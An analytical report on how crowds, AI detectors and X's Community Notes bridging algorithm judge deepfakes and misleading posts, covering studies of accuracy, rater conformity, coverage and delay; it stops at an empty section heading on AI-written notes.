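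Once the crowd had seen the detector's estimates, its average ratings across the 50 main clips still separated deepfakes from real clips better than the detector or the unaided crowd did. Showing everyone the same answer can therefore improve average accuracy while making people's errors more alike. This is most dangerous on unfamiliar material, where the shared answer is more likely to be wrong.

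Berger and colleagues tested a way to use an AI system's answer without showing it to anyone. A person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, including the deepfake clips, medical images and online reviews. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 20 to 49% of cases.

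Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's correct answer after giving a different one switched to it only 34% of the time, while the second person, judging alone, agreed with it 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw that answer after giving their own rejected it 80% of the time. If human errors were unrelated to the AI's, the second person should have been right about as often as people usually are. The cases the AI got wrong evidently tended to fool people too, even when they had not seen its answer.

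The procedure also isn't necessarily better than the AI alone. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h = 0.66 and a = 0.80, as in the deepfake experiment, the result is 79%. That is higher than the 73% participants achieved after seeing the detector's estimate, but no higher than the detector's own 80%.

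Combining people's and machines' judgments can work better than using either alone when each catches what the other misses. In the deepfake experiment, the crowd was right on eight clips where the detector was wrong or undecided, and the detector was right on at least five where the crowd was wrong. Both failed on only two. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, a 2026 comparison of 200 people with 95 detectors, also found that people and detectors made complementary errors and that combining their judgments gave better results. Its videos included everyday scenes filmed on phones, which are closer to what people post than the actors' clips are.

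### A forum that judges in public

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI decide together whether images, videos and audio clips are real or AI-generated. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied the forum's activity from May 2025, when a moderation bot began to collect answers and summarise opinion, to April 2026.

Members submit two kinds of post. In a Help post, the submitter doesn't know whether the item is real and wants advice. In a Guess post, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to guess it. Anyone who calls an item AI-generated has to give a reason. Nobody may reveal the answer to a Guess post in the comments, so the submitter tells the bot privately. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer along with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the commenters leaned towards "AI". Commenters can read each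 other's comments before the answer is published.

Submitters supplied an answer for 329 of the 898 Guess posts, and 285 of those also had enough early comments for a score. Elmas treated a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI" and found that the forum was right on 72.3% of the 285 posts. Someone who always answered "real" would have been right on 58%. The forum caught 95 of the 119 AI items and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones. These figures give a d' of about 1.27 and a c of about −0.20.

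That is fairly good discrimination compared with individuals in the experiments described earlier, though the items were different. The forum's bias towards "AI" is more unusual, since most of those groups leaned towards "real" or towards neither answer. People who join a group dedicated to finding AI content may be more suspicious than average, and having to justify a verdict of "AI" but not one of "real" doesn't seem to have discouraged them. The published figures imply accuracies of 72% for photographs, 75% for videos and 76% for digital art. These are too close to tell apart with so few posts, although Elmas describes performance as varying substantially between types of media.

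The forum also became more suspicious over the year. The average score rose by 1.6 percentage points a month on AI items and by 1.3 points on real ones, although the second trend could be due to chance. The odds that the forum would flag a real item grew by about 16% a month, which would compound to roughly fivefold over 11 months. Its success on AI items seems to have grown at a similar rate. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved while sensitivity stayed about the same. Accuracy did not change significantly, since the extra hits roughly offset the extra false alarms, although Elmas states in the introduction that it declined.

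On a platform where most items are real, the same drift would lower accuracy. The cause of the drift is unclear. Members may have grown warier as AI content spread, or submitters may have started choosing stranger real photographs. Better generators could also have made real and AI items harder to tell apart, but that alone would not explain why the forum caught more of the AI items.

### How many comments it took

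To see how individual opinions added up, Elmas picked out comments that gave a verdict and an explicit reason, and used language models to classify them. On the Guess posts with known answers, 66% of these comments were right. Taking the majority of such comments on each post gave 64%, so at first sight pooling achieved nothing. The results varied greatly with the number of comments:

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority correct |
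|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, both agreeing | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

The low score for three comments came mainly from false alarms, since 9 of the 11 wrong verdicts were real items called AI. If three commenters were each right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 72% of the time. A score of 45% would then be unlikely by chance, even with only 20 posts, so shared suspicion probably contributed by letting two suspicious commenters outvote a third who was right.

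Elmas concludes that pooling works once enough people explain their reasoning. This may be true, but the comparison is weak. Only 27 posts had four or more reasoned comments, and nobody controlled how many comments each post received. An item with an obvious flaw might attract more explanations and also be easier to judge. The share of real items also differed. The published precision and recall imply that 14 of the 20 posts with three comments were real, compared with 13 of the 27 with four or more. A suspicious crowd does worse when more of the items are real, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap between 45% and 85%.

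The bot's score was right on 72% of posts and the majority of reasoned comments on 64%, counting only posts where the two could be compared. The score draws on the wider discussion, so it may have included useful information from people who didn't state their reasons in the form Elmas searched for.

### Which evidence reached the summaries

Elmas also classified the kinds of evidence in 10,745 reasoned comments and in 821 short summaries that the bot began to write in February 2026. A comment or summary could contain several kinds.

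| Kind of evidence | In comments | In summaries | Comments using it that concluded "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible details | 70.5% | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Plausibility of the scene | 20.7% | 22.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency across frames or images | 10.4% | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI systems | 8.1% | 11.4% | 37.8% |
| Expertise in the subject shown | 4.4% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| Provenance | 3.9% | 20.6% | 31.7% |

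Overall, commenters concluded "AI" in 53.1% of comments. Those who pointed to body parts or rendering faults reached that verdict about two thirds of the time, and those who mentioned the sound 74% of the time. Those who traced an item to its source, or who knew about AI systems or the subject, usually concluded that it was real. Elmas infers that the forum relies too much on appearance and neglects more reliable evidence. This is plausible, but the table shows only which verdict accompanied each kind of evidence, not how often that verdict was right.

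The most striking change is in provenance, which appeared in 3.9% of comments but 20.6% of summaries. Elmas interprets this as a filter in which one person finds the source and participants then give that discovery more weight than many vague impressions. But part of the increase is automatic, because a summary covers many comments. If each comment had an independent 3.9% chance of citing a source, a thread of six comments would have a 21% chance of containing at least one citation. By the same reasoning, almost every summary should mention visible or audible details, but only 68.8% did. The summaries therefore do seem to have favoured provenance over appearance, though by less than the fivefold increase suggests.

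The summaries and comments also came from different mixes of posts. Of the 821 summaries, 774 were about Help posts, where members can freely link to a source. The comments came from both Help and Guess posts, and the rule against revealing the answer in Guess posts discourages such links. Elmas could not check the forum's accuracy on Help posts because they have no verified answers. The 72.3% score comes entirely from Guess posts, so the rise in provenance evidence can't explain it. A false claim about an item's source could also spread through a thread as easily as a true one.

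The 72.3% accuracy may not hold for what people usually see online. Submitters chose the items as challenges, and 63% of Guess posts had no verified answer. Submitters who replied to the bot may have posted different kinds of items from those who didn't, and nobody else checked their answers. Comparing the figure with the 62% accuracy in Microsoft's quiz, as Elmas does, doesn't establish that discussion helps, because the quiz's players judged different images.

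It is also unclear from the study how many of the verdicts were independent. Someone who points out a strange shadow may lead later readers to look at it and perhaps find it strange too. Elmas acknowledges that such herding could have raised both the apparent agreement and the measured accuracy, and plans to compare the first comment on each post with those that followed. A fairer test of discussion would give the same items to two groups, only one of which could read earlier comments.

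## How Community Notes turns ratings into a verdict

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones the public sees. The algorithm gives credit mainly for agreement between raters who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. The bot on r/RealOrAI, by contrast, reports which way commenters lean without accounting for who usually agrees with whom.

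### From a draft to a public note

Suppose a user wants to add a note saying that a post's picture of a flooded airport is AI-generated. They must first join Community Notes, which requires an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). At first they can only rate other people's notes. Twitter announced in 2022 that new contributors could start writing once their Rating Impact, a score based on how they rate, had risen from zero to five. AI systems can also write notes if their operators enrol them. X's rules limit these systems' notes to 280 characters and require each note to link to a source.

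Other contributors see the proposed note under the post and mark it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. They don't vote on whether the airport picture is synthetic, or directly on whether the note is true.

Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, visible only to contributors. If enough raters across viewpoints find it helpful, it becomes Currently Rated Helpful and appears under the post for everyone. If they find it unhelpful, it becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful. Only about one note in ten reaches the public. Most of the rest stay at Needs More Ratings, which isn't a verdict, because a note can remain there if it is poor, divides raters or attracts few of them.

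The system recalculates the scores every hour, so a status can change in either direction until X locks it two weeks after the note is created.

### The model behind the score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who designed the algorithm, describe it in *Birdwatch*. It counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

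- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is this rater's generosity compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

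Nobody tells the system who is left-wing or right-wing. It finds all these values together, by choosing the ones that make this total as small as possible:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 Σ(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 Σ(f_u² + f_n²)

People who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the line. The last two sums penalise large values (regularisation), which limits how much a few ratings can shift the estimates. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n. The model therefore attributes most of a note's approval to viewpoint when the approval could come either from the note's quality or from raters who share its viewpoint.

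According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the core scorer currently publishes a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. The 0.40 threshold already applied in 2022, but other details depend on the version of the code. For the Not Helpful status, *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cut-off of −0.05, while *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives −0.08. Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, can also publish notes that have fewer ratings. It has its own threshold, so a note with an i_n below 0.40 can now be published.

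### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose that notes A and B each have 40 ratings, 32 of them Helpful and 8 Not Helpful. All of A's raters belong to one camp, at +1 on the line. Half of B's raters are at +1 and half at −1, and 16 of the 20 in each camp chose Helpful. Let μ + i_u be 0.2 for every rater. The average rating is 0.8 for both notes, so the remaining 0.6 must come from i_n and f_n.

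Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n currently works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. The penalty on f_n is a fifth as large, equivalent to about 1.8 ratings.

Both camps approved of note B. The viewpoint term can't explain this, because raising the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other. The model therefore sets f_n to 0, and i_n is 40 × 0.6/(40 + 9), or 0.49.

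For note A, i_n and f_n would explain the ratings equally well, so the penalties decide. The model minimises

40(0.6 − i_n − f_n)² + 9i_n² + 1.8f_n²

which makes f_n five times as large as i_n.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | none cast | 16 of 20 |
| i_n | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| f_n | 0.48 | 0 |
| Status | Needs More Ratings | Helpful, if it passes the other gates |

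The model now predicts that the −1 camp would reject note A, although nobody from that camp has rated it. If five people from that camp rated it and four chose Helpful, i_n would rise from 0.10 to 0.41 and the note could go public. A few ratings from the camp that hasn't yet rated a note can therefore matter more than dozens from the camp that already approves.

The example holds the raters' values fixed, whereas the real system re-estimates everything together. It also places the camps further from the center than many real raters are. If the raters were at 0.5 instead of 1, note A would have an i_n of 0.24 and an f_n of 0.61, and would fail both tests.

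The threshold also depends on how many people rate a note. With only ten ratings, split between the camps and just as favourable, note B would score 0.32 and stay hidden. It would need 18 ratings to pass. Laprevotte found that, of about 530,000 waiting notes that met every other requirement of the core scorer, a third had enough support per rating but too few ratings.

A Helpful rating can count against a note. If a generous rater has a μ + i_u of 0.7, their Helpful rating, which is scored as 1, is only 0.3 above their baseline. For a note just above 0.40, that lowers the average.

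### What the number measures

A high i_n means people with different rating histories found a note helpful. This counts as evidence of the note's truth only under certain conditions. Raters in both camps must know something about the facts or check them, and must care more about accuracy than tone. They must also report their own opinion instead of guessing what others will say. The two camps' mistakes must differ, and the line of viewpoints must capture whatever makes them differ.

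The airport picture could easily violate the condition about mistakes. If it is AI-generated but convincing enough to fool both left and right, both camps may reject a note that correctly says so. If it is a real photograph with odd reflections, both may approve a note that wrongly calls it AI-generated. The viewpoint term can account only for errors that differ between the camps, so an error that both make shifts i_n. Bridging thus removes the political part of the correlation between raters' errors but leaves the part that comes from the item itself.

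Wojcik and colleagues point out that helpfulness and accuracy can diverge, since readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, or like a weak one because it fits their beliefs. They therefore also ran survey experiments to test whether the selected notes changed people's agreement with misleading claims.

### The case for bridging, and the reply

Before 28 February 2022, Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Under that rule, one side could publish a note by itself if the other side didn't rate it, and note A would have needed only two more of its 40 ratings to be Helpful. Wojcik and colleagues found that people with different political affiliations preferred the notes chosen by bridging to those chosen by the old rule. They also argue that a correction has to be acceptable to the people it corrects, and cite a survey in which about 70%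 of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Meta defends its version in similar terms on its *Community Notes* page, saying that notes reflect a range of perspectives and that contributors, not Meta, decide their content.

Critics reply that the rule fails where corrections matter most. When one camp is attached to a false claim, an accurate note may get support only from the other camp and end up like note A. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) make this criticism in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election were never shown to the public.

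The two positions are compatible. Bridging sets a strict criterion, which should reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. The false rejections fall mostly on divisive subjects, so the absence of a note is weak evidence that a political post is accurate.

It is less certain that bridging improved the notes. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the change and asked ten evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Contributors' estimated positions became less polarised. Negative ratings rose from 32% to 39% of interactions between contributors, but depended less on which camp the contributors were in. Bertani and colleagues suggest that people were rejecting notes to build up Rating Impact. This can explain little of the rise, because Twitter introduced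 that requirement only in September 2022, the last month they studied.

### Raters who are scored on agreement

Rating Impact goes up when a contributor's rating matches the status the note eventually gets, and down when it doesn't. The company, quoted in Social Media Today, says contributors earn it by rating a note before it has a status. This stops them from copying a published verdict but still rewards them for predicting it. A similar measure, "rater helpfulness", affects whose ratings count. A 2024 version of the Community Notes documentation says a second round of scoring leaves out contributors who fall below 0.66 on this measure.

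Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this pushes people in the minority to conform. They reran the algorithm week by week on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the centre.

Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint (f_u·f_n) had a correlation of 0.79 with the rating before October and 0.53 afterwards. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

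The paper models each rating as a compromise:

reported rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

If ρ is 0.5, someone who thinks a note deserves 0 but expects a consensus of 0.8 reports 0.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold and everyone reports honestly (ρ = 1), i_n approaches the note's true helpfulness as raters and notes accumulate. This result no longer holds when raters conform to the consensus they expect. In the earlier example, four people in the −1 camp could get note A published by marking it Helpful because they expected it to pass, even though the two camps didn't actually agree about it.

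Their alternative weights raters by consistency. It first fits the usual model and calculates how far each person's ratings are from its predictions. It then fits the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1/σ_u², where σ_u² is that rater's average squared prediction error. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as they do so predictably. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

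Predicting ratings better doesn't necessarily mean judging notes better, though. Someone who always votes with their camp can be very predictable, so this method could give them more weight than a careful rater whose ratings the model sometimes predicts wrongly.

These figures are also weaker evidence of conformity than they appear, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of one change from the effects of others at about the same time. The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note around then, new contributors were joining, and Elon Musk took over the company that October. Polarisation in the estimated positions had been falling since March 2022, according to Bertani and colleagues, so part of the later fall may be a continuation of that trend.

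The 1,202 raters also had less reason to conform than the argument assumes, for at least part of the period. They were already active, and an announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* says that in September only new contributors had to earn the right to write notes, and that the company extended this to existing members later. After October, the model's error in predicting ratings one week ahead rose by 76%. If people had all been aiming at the same expected consensus, their ratings might have become easier to predict. Conformity is a plausible result of the scoring rule, but this study doesn't establish how much of it occurred.

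### Verdicts that don't last

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that became public between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health or politics, and notes on posts by accounts with many followers, were more likely to disappear.

Publication changes who rates a note. The number of ratings per 15 minutes jumped by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People whose rating history resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while people with an opposing history became more negative. The opposing group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication, but even so few people can matter. In the worked example, if note A went public at 0.41, five Not Helpful ratings from the −1 camp would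 bring it back down to 0.32.

Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that opponents gave after publication, and the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that notes disappeared more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. Their best evidence is that opponents also became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. But leaving out a note's critics would raise its score whether or not the critics were right. Some notes must also have crossed 0.40 because their early ratings happened to be favourable, and their scores would have fallen back without any hostility from opponents.

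The way the study identified opponents adds some circularity, because some people may have counted as opponents partly for rejecting the notes in question. The study placed every rater and note in a 200-dimensional space by estimating about 156 million coordinates from 35 million ratings, without penalizing large values. Those ratings included some given after publication.

A small group of very active raters also strongly influences which notes are published. Nudo and colleagues analysed 184 million ratings and found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of them. The most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran the algorithm without some of them, the set of published notes changed substantially. Removing a lot of data would change some borderline results in any system, but here the outcome often depended on a few dozen users.

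### Honest raters and missing ratings

Nobody knows each note's true i_n, so we can't use real data to measure how often the algorithm misjudges a note. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated notes and raters with known values and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings. In the tests described here, every simulated rater was honest but could have a viewpoint, a level of generosity and a preference for certain notes.

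When all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes and neither group was polarised, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With 20,000 notes and a realistic, uneven spread of ratings, it left out more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition. It left out more than 80% when raters differed widely in generosity, presumably because it is hard to tell from a few ratings whether a note is good or its raters are lenient. When the notes were strongly polarised, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.

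In the simulation, "unhelpful" means that a note's true values fail the publication test, so a note with a true i_n of 0.39 counts as an error. The figures therefore don't mean that 80% of real notes are false. They show that bias can do serious damage even when raters act in good faith. Both kinds of error became rarer when raters preferred to judge notes from the opposite side, as bridging requires. In the same simulations, a small minority of dishonest raters could also keep helpful notes hidden.

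### More than one line of division

This method assumes that raters disagree along a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested that assumption in *Two Fault Lines* by refitting the model to 213 million ratings with two dimensions. The first corresponded to political left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of ratings they had left out when fitting the model, while adding a third improved them little.

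Two conservatives may disagree about whether to trust public health agencies. If both approve a note that cites such an agency, they have bridged that division, but the current model places them at the same point and doesn't count their agreement as bridging.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second dimension to the model wouldn't necessarily get the unpublished notes published, because their i_n was low in both versions of the model, and some may simply be less helpful. But it would show that people at one end of the trust dimension support them, whereas the current model shows only that they are weakly polarised and have limited appeal. X would still have to decide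 whether a note that cites a health agency should need approval from people who distrust health agencies.

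## How accurate Community Notes are, including on synthetic media

A note can be false even if raters who usually disagree approve it, and a true note helps only if people see it in time. Judging Community Notes therefore requires measuring the share of public notes that are right (roughly, precision), the share of misleading posts that get a public note (roughly, recall), and how long notes take to appear. The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. The evidence on coverage and delay is broader and much less favorable.

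### Whether public notes are right

The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA. Researchers collected 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, found 657 about COVID-19 vaccines, and checked a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before settling their differences.

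UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that the reviewers rated 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The other 2% were partially accurate, meaning they addressed conclusions scientists still debate. In a sample of 205, that is 200 accurate notes, four partially accurate and one inaccurate. Given sampling error alone, the true share of notes that are not entirely accurate could be between about 1% and 6%.

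It is less clear how far the result applies to other notes. Vaccine safety has a large medical literature, and 93% of the sampled notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility. A contributor who thinks a video is AI-generated seldom has anything comparable to cite. One of the study's co-authors said that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Contributors choose which posts to correct, so a sample of their notes contains few claims that they found too hard to check.

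Expert audits of other topics are scarce. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a September 2026 paper by Miller, Baxter and colleagues from X's Community Notes team, still cited only the JAMA study as evidence that notes are accurate. Laprevotte cites a 2022 comparison in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed.

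A small check of notes on a political topic gave a less favourable result, though it covered proposed notes instead of public ones. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined 60 proposed notes about one false election rumour and found that 51 were accurate, while eight argued that the rumour was true. None of the 60 became public, so the raters withheld the accurate notes as well as the false ones.

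### How many misleading posts get a note

In Laprevotte's data, X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems proposed between November 2025 and August 2026. This is not the share of misleading posts that received a note, because some proposed notes should not be published, several can be proposed for the same post, and many misleading posts never have one proposed. Laprevotte also cites a study by De and colleagues, which counted posts and found that 91% of those with at least one proposed note never had one published.

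Other researchers have started from a set of false or misleading posts and looked for notes. Fortune (2024) reports one such check by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about US elections showed no accurate correction. This is the 74% figure in the previous section. The think tank ISD examined widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, looked at claims about the 2026 midterms, as described in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

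| Reported by | Material checked | Share with a public note |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Misleading posts about US elections, 2024 | 26% |
| ISD | False claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 | 10% |
| The Straits Times | False claims about the US midterms, 2026 | 7% |

The table doesn't establish that coverage is falling, because each group chose its posts differently. The posts are also about elections and disasters, where people disagree sharply or events move fast, and coverage of ordinary scams could be much better. Still, the low 2026 figure came after a large increase in published notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching the public each day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

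Writing more notes can't fix every cause of low coverage. Among notes that still need ratings, 54% have fewer than ten, the number X's team describes as the effective minimum for publication. More raters would help those notes. The notes on the Los Angeles rumour already had plenty of ratings, but a tracking tool classed nearly all of them as deadlocked, so extra ratings would help only if they broke the deadlock.

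### How long a note takes

ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its public note, and Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours. The two figures are compatible, since a few very slow notes raise an average much more than a median.

Rating accounts for only part of the delay. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, of data from September 2025 to March 2026, reports that human-written notes that got a verdict took a median of 6.3 hours to get it. Much of the remaining time probably passes before anyone writes a note. A note that doesn't succeed quickly may never succeed. Laprevotte found that 44% of older notes with enough support per rating but too few ratings received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

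The delay matters because notes slow the spread of a post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% after a note appeared. But Laprevotte cites earlier studies in which notes became visible only after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred. If 20% of the reposts are still to come, cutting them by 46% removes about 9% of all reposts. The same note would remove 23% if it appeared halfway through the reposts.

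### Notes on synthetic images and video

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of notes on visual media. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs about 152,000 notes with the posts they address. The researchers classified the pictures and videos as AI-generated, edited, or miscaptioned (genuine material with a misleading description).

Miscaptioned material made up 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries, while AI-generated material made up 16% and 13%. A reader who can always tell real media from synthetic media could therefore still be fooled by most of these posts, because they use real images and videos.

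| Material | Median hours to first note | Posts with a verdict on any note | Share of notes that were Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Edited images | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |

AI-generated videos took longer to get a first note, but raters reached a verdict more often, and that verdict was more often Helpful. The last column almost certainly counts only notes that reached a verdict, since 81% of all notes could hardly be Helpful when barely a third of the posts had a verdict. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that roughly 29% of the AI-generated videos got a Helpful note, compared with 21% of the miscaptioned ones. This advantage mostly disappears for images. Edited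 images have a slightly higher Helpful share than AI-generated ones in the table from Chrysidis and colleagues, although they state that AI-generated material had the highest share in both media.

The longer wait could be harmful, because AI-generated material spreads unusually well. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among the most popular videos as among all videos.

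These figures don't measure how often the notes were right. To label a post, the researchers searched its note for phrases such as "AI-generated" and also gave the post, picture and note to a language model, Gemma 3, to label. If the two labels differed, they ran the model again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority of the three answers. If a note wrongly called a real video AI-generated, the video would probably be labelled AI-generated in the dataset, and a Helpful verdict on that note would count as a success. The researchers checked 600 entries by hand and agreed with 91% of the AI-generated labels for images and 87% for videos. But they checked the posts together with their notes, so this mainly tests whether the labels match the notes.

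Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree quickly because current AI videos contain recognisable flaws. That is plausible, but the dataset includes only posts that somebody had already challenged. A synthetic video that fooled everyone would have no note calling it AI-generated, so it would be missing from these figures. AI videos may also be less political than miscaptioned footage of wars and protests, which would make agreement easier regardless of how good the evidence is.

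The researchers also couldn't include posts that had disappeared by the time they collected the data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite a finding that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post. The data therefore probably omit some of the most effective notes, perhaps more in one category than in another.

### Chatbots as evidence

Some contributors support a note by asking a chatbot about the picture and linking to its answer. In CONVEX, 9% of notes on AI-generated images and 12% of notes on AI-generated videos named a specific AI system. Grok, X's own chatbot, was named most often, accounting for 47% of these mentions for images and 39% for videos. Many of the names appeared inside links, including links to Grok's replies on X and to shared ChatGPT conversations. Not every mention is a citation, since contributors who name the video generator Sora are probably identifying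 where the video came from.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested how accurate such answers are on about 21,700 images, half from the AI-generated category and half miscaptioned. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones. Its sensitivity (d') was therefore about 0.9, close to that of the lay participants who judged evidence photographs for Tan and colleagues, and its criterion (c) was about 0.4. GPT-5-mini did somewhat better, recognising 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagging 15% of the real ones. Grok's hit rate fell from 61% on images from early 2023 to 46% on those from late 2025.

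These scores are approximate because the test used labels derived from notes. It also gave the models only the image, whereas Grok on X can search for the image's source. Even so, a contributor who cites Grok's assessment of a picture's appearance adds about as much as one more ordinary person's opinion, though readers may take it for a technical finding.

The harm could be greater if many people consult the same chatbot. Raters from both camps could then approve the same mistake, which bridging can't remove.

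### Mistaken notes

In October 2025, MSNBC posted a clip of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests. An AI system called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly said the footage dated from 2017, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes. X never published the note, but contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread widely. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it for a post that he later deleted. The AI system eventually acknowledged the error.

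Grok made matters worse. For days, its replies dated the footage to 2017 and treated the unpublished note as a fact-check, according to the debunking site That's Nonsense. Because notes and Grok cite each other, one mistake can look independently confirmed. The rating system worked as intended by keeping the note off the post, but readers can't tell from a screenshot how little support a note had.

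Community Notes also make the opposite error. In October 2023, a note called a real war image AI-generated. In March 2026, X announced that anyone who posts AI-generated video of an armed conflict without saying so will lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, 404 Media reports. A Community Note is one of the signals that bring a post to X's attention, so a mistaken note could now cost someone who shared genuine footage that revenue.

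Anecdotes like these can't establish how often notes are wrong. If 0.5% of the 91,670 notes in Laprevotte's data were inaccurate, as in the JAMA sample, there would be about 460 wrong notes in under ten months. Journalists could then report a different one every day even though 99.5% of notes were accurate. Errors that nobody famous repeats may also go unreported, so a short list of known mistakes doesn't show that the error rate is low.

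### Notes written by AI

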